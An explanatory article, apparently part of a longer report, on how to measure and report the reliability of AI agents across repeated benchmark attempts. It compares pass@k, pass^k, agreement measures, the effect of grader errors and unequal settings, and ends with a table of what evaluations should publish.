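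Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. Both bound the mean, but the scores that a single run of the benchmark could plausibly produce fall in a narrower range. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, yet its ten runs all scored between 31.6% and 37.0%. To reach 52.9% in one run, the agent would have to be lucky on nearly all the uncertain tasks at once, but good and bad luck largely cancel out over 500 tasks.

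### A small gap can mean steady failure

A small difference between pass@k and pass^k shows that a model's results are repeatable, but those results may be failures. MiniMax-M2.5 has the smallest difference on Thinkingbox-Bench because it failed 504 of the 507 tasks on every attempt.

Less extreme cases are easier to misread. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents fill in the spreadsheets auditors use to record their checks, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, about ten on average. Eleven models each attempted 45 tasks eight times. The table shows four of the models.

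| Model | Mean success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 39 | 20 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4% | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.9% | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The last three models score within two points of one another on a single attempt, but their pass^8 scores are 0.16, 0.00 and 0.18. Gemini has the smallest gap of the eleven models and the lowest mean. Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.2 have the same gap of 19 tasks, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt is almost three times as high for Opus.

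Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures are easier to manage when they recur on the same tasks, so a small gap is still an advantage between models with similar means. An audit firm might therefore prefer Gemini to Kimi K3, particularly if it could predict which tasks Gemini would fail. Task type is of some help in predicting this, since the average pass rate across the eleven models was 94.5% for checking that journal entries were complete and 4.2% for accounts receivable. But the argument is not a reason to prefer Gemini to Opus 5.5.

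*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a different gap. It reports pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3, and treats a small gap between pass@1 and pass^3 as a sign of high consistency. This can fail when successes are rare. Suppose a model solves every item exactly once in 20 attempts. Its pass@1, the mean success rate, is 0.05 and its pass^20 is 0. The gap is only five points, even though no item gets the same result on every attempt. Mistral-Large-3 comes close to this on Thinkingbox-Bench. Its mean is less than five points above its pass^20, yet it solved a quarter of the tasks at least once and none reliably. Pass@20 minus pass^20 shows the inconsistency because it counts every item with mixed results equally.

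Some benchmarks include tasks on which almost every agent repeats the same mistake. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that analyse factory data change their plans when a check fails, for example when a gauge turns out to be unreliable. On the 18 tasks that required a different analysis, 13 agents took the right route in only 6 of 234 first attempts. Pass@k can't exceed k times the mean success rate, so if later attempts went no better, pass@3 on these tasks would average at most about 8%. The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 would then also be at most about 8 points, because the agents nearly always failed.

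### More agreement without more accuracy

If a developer retrained Model B to behave like Model A, unanimity would rise from 0 to 1.0 and pairwise agreement from 0.3 to 1.0. The mean would stay at 0.6, but majority-vote accuracy would fall from 1.0 to 0.6. Before retraining, Model B's wrong answers vary between runs, so the correct answer gets the most votes on every question. After retraining, the model would give the same wrong answer in every run on the questions it misses, and that answer would win the vote.

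Agents can also repeat actions across attempts at tasks they never solve. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares the actions agents take in different attempts at the same customer-service task. Of 50 airline tasks, Qwen2.5-7B never solved 31 and always solved one. Its actions were about as similar across attempts on the tasks it never solved (a consistency score of 0.50) as on those it sometimes solved (0.46), so the score was little help in predicting whether it would succeed.

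Agreement between runs can help a system decide when to answer, but the resulting accuracy covers only the questions it answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time on questions where three runs agreed, which was 6 to 14 points above their usual accuracy. But the runs agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions, so a system that answered only when they agreed would have answered about half of all questions correctly and declined many that a single run gets right. Taking the majority of three runs on every question raised accuracy by only 0 to 2 points. A column of mean success rates should include the 88% figure only if the share of questions answered is next to it.

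### Formulas applied to the average

As the three HumanEval problems showed, putting a benchmark's mean success rate into the pass@k formula gives too high a score when p varies between items. Milletarì and Kundu note that this shortcut also changes pass^k, which comes out too low because xᵏ is convex. The shortcut therefore understates a model's reliability and overstates the benefit of retrying.

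With 20 attempts, the errors are enormous:

| Model | pass^20 from the mean | Tasks solved all 20 times | pass@20 from the mean | Actual pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.03% | 47.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.001% | 13.4% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| o3-pro | practically 0 | 0.8% | 98.6% | 61.5% |

The share of tasks a model solves on all 20 attempts also can't be converted back into its mean success rate per attempt. Claude Opus 5 has a mean of 66.5%, but taking the twentieth root of its all-20 score, 0.475, gives 96%. The estimate is too high because the model succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

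### Scores from unequal conditions

In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher pass^k than Claude Fable 5.1 at every k from 1 to 8, but comparing Opus's pass^3 of 0.54 with Fable's pass^2 of 0.56 would put Fable ahead. Almost any model will also look more consistent with two attempts per task than with eight, because the gap between pass@k and pass^k widens as k increases. For Kimi K3, the gap is 0.24 at k = 2, 0.44 at k = 4 and 0.58 at k = 8.

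Similar names can refer to different calculations. The main score in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), "Mean Criteria@3", is the share of grading criteria met, averaged over three runs, not the best of three. Claude Fable 5 leads on this score with 56.4%, but its pass@8 is only 20.1%. Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest pass@8 (21.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol the highest pass^8 (2.6%). Papers also calculate pass@1 in different ways. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang and colleagues made three attempts at each task but calculated pass@1 from the first alone, which is unbiased but noisier than using all three. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers rarely report how many runs they used to calculate pass@1.

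Settings can matter more than the choice of model. *FinancialAuditBench* varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before acting, and the model's mean success rate rose from 23.6% at the lowest setting to 71.1% at the highest. The main comparison used medium effort, at which Astra scored 43.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.2%. At the highest setting, Astra would have beaten Opus at medium effort, but at a cost of $8.27 per attempt instead of $3.30. Temperature matters too, since DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points at temperature 0.

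Changing the grader can change the result even if the model's output stays the same. Peng and colleagues' automatic scorer marks an agent wrong if it runs a forbidden analysis at all, while human experts judged whether the final report relied on invalid evidence. On a sample of decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, accuracy was 17% under the scorer and 50% under the experts. Where the agent should have continued, it was 90% under the scorer and 75% under the experts. Neither grade is simply the correct one, because the scorer assesses the agent's actions and the experts assessed what it told its user.

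Even a good grader can lower pass^k when a task has many criteria. The model that grades *APEX-Accounting* agreed with human experts on 97% of individual criteria, but it rejected 21 of the 820 (2.6%) that the experts considered met. A typical task has ten criteria. If such mistakes were independent, a perfect response would be graded as meeting all ten only 77% of the time, and a perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 13%. Mistakes that recur on the same criterion would lower pass^8 less. The best pass^8 was 2.6%, well below 13%, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall from 100%, but the shortfall doesn't measure the agents' unreliability alone.

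Benchmarks also differ in how they treat technical errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts them as failures, *FinancialAuditBench* repeats the affected runs, and Benchek and colleagues exclude those runs. If 1% of a perfect agent's attempts ended in a random connection error, its pass^20 would be 0.82 if the errors counted as failures and 1 if the affected runs were repeated.

A simulated user's mistakes may also depend on what the agent asks, and so differ between models. On Thinkingbox-Bench, two judge models flagged 6.3% of the simulated user's follow-up messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency may therefore come from the simulated user.

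### Many attempts against one

On Thinkingbox-Bench, o3-pro's pass@20 (61.5%) is almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's mean (61.9%). A chart of those two numbers would make the models look equal, although o3-pro succeeds on 19% of its attempts. Similarly, Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 is 23 points above Claude Opus 5's mean, but Qwen3.8-27B's mean is 15 points below Claude Opus 5's.

Comparing many attempts with one makes sense if the user can recognise a success and the comparison includes the cost. In *FinancialAuditBench*, an attempt by GPT-5.6 Terra costs $0.40 and one by Claude Opus 5.5 costs $3.30. Eight attempts by Terra would cost $3.20 and include a success on 64% of tasks, compared with 69% for a single attempt by Opus. Opus still leads by 5 points, but the models' means are 29 points apart. This leaves out the cost of finding the correct spreadsheet among Terra's eight. Auditors would take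 an estimated 2 to 12 hours to complete one of these tasks by hand, so checking eight versions could easily cost more than all the attempts.

Two models' pass@k curves can also cross, so the model that scores lower with one attempt can score higher with many. A fair chart shows both models at every k, or at the same total cost, with a note on who or what picks the successful attempt.

### What an evaluation should publish

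Most of these mistakes are possible only because the published scores leave out information the evaluator already had. The table lists the minimum a reader would need to check the scores or calculate different ones.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of attempts n and successes c for every item | Calculate the mean, every pass@k and pass^k up to n, and their uncertainty, and compare models item by item |
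| The final answer from each attempt, and the rule for deciding when two answers match | Calculate the majority vote, unanimity and pairwise agreement |
| The value of k and the formula behind each score | Tell unbiased estimates from plug-in ones, and averages from best-of-k scores |
| The model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, agent program and limits on time, steps and tokens | Judge whether two scores describe comparable systems |
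| What counts as one attempt, what is reset between attempts, and what happens after a technical error | Judge whether the attempts were fresh, and whether failures came from the model |
| The grader, and how often it accepts wrong work and rejects correct work | Estimate how far grading errors could move pass@k and pass^k |
| The cost of an attempt | Compare models at equal cost |

The first row matters most and takes little space. For Thinkingbox-Bench, it would be 507 success counts per model. A benchmark that keeps its tasks secret can publish these counts too, because they don't reveal the content of the tasks. If publishing them is still too much, a histogram of the counts is enough to compute every pass@k and pass^k, though it doesn't allow comparisons on the same item.

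The evaluator should fix the number of attempts, n, before starting and choose the main score to suit the intended user, so that nobody can pick the most flattering k afterwards. The result for one model then fits in a few lines. For example, Kimi-K3 made 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, at temperature 1.0 and medium reasoning effort, with technical errors counted as failures. Its mean success rate was 57.4%, with a 95% interval of 54.3% to 60.4% for tasks of this kind. It solved 68 tasks on every attempt, 408 on some attempts and 31 on none.
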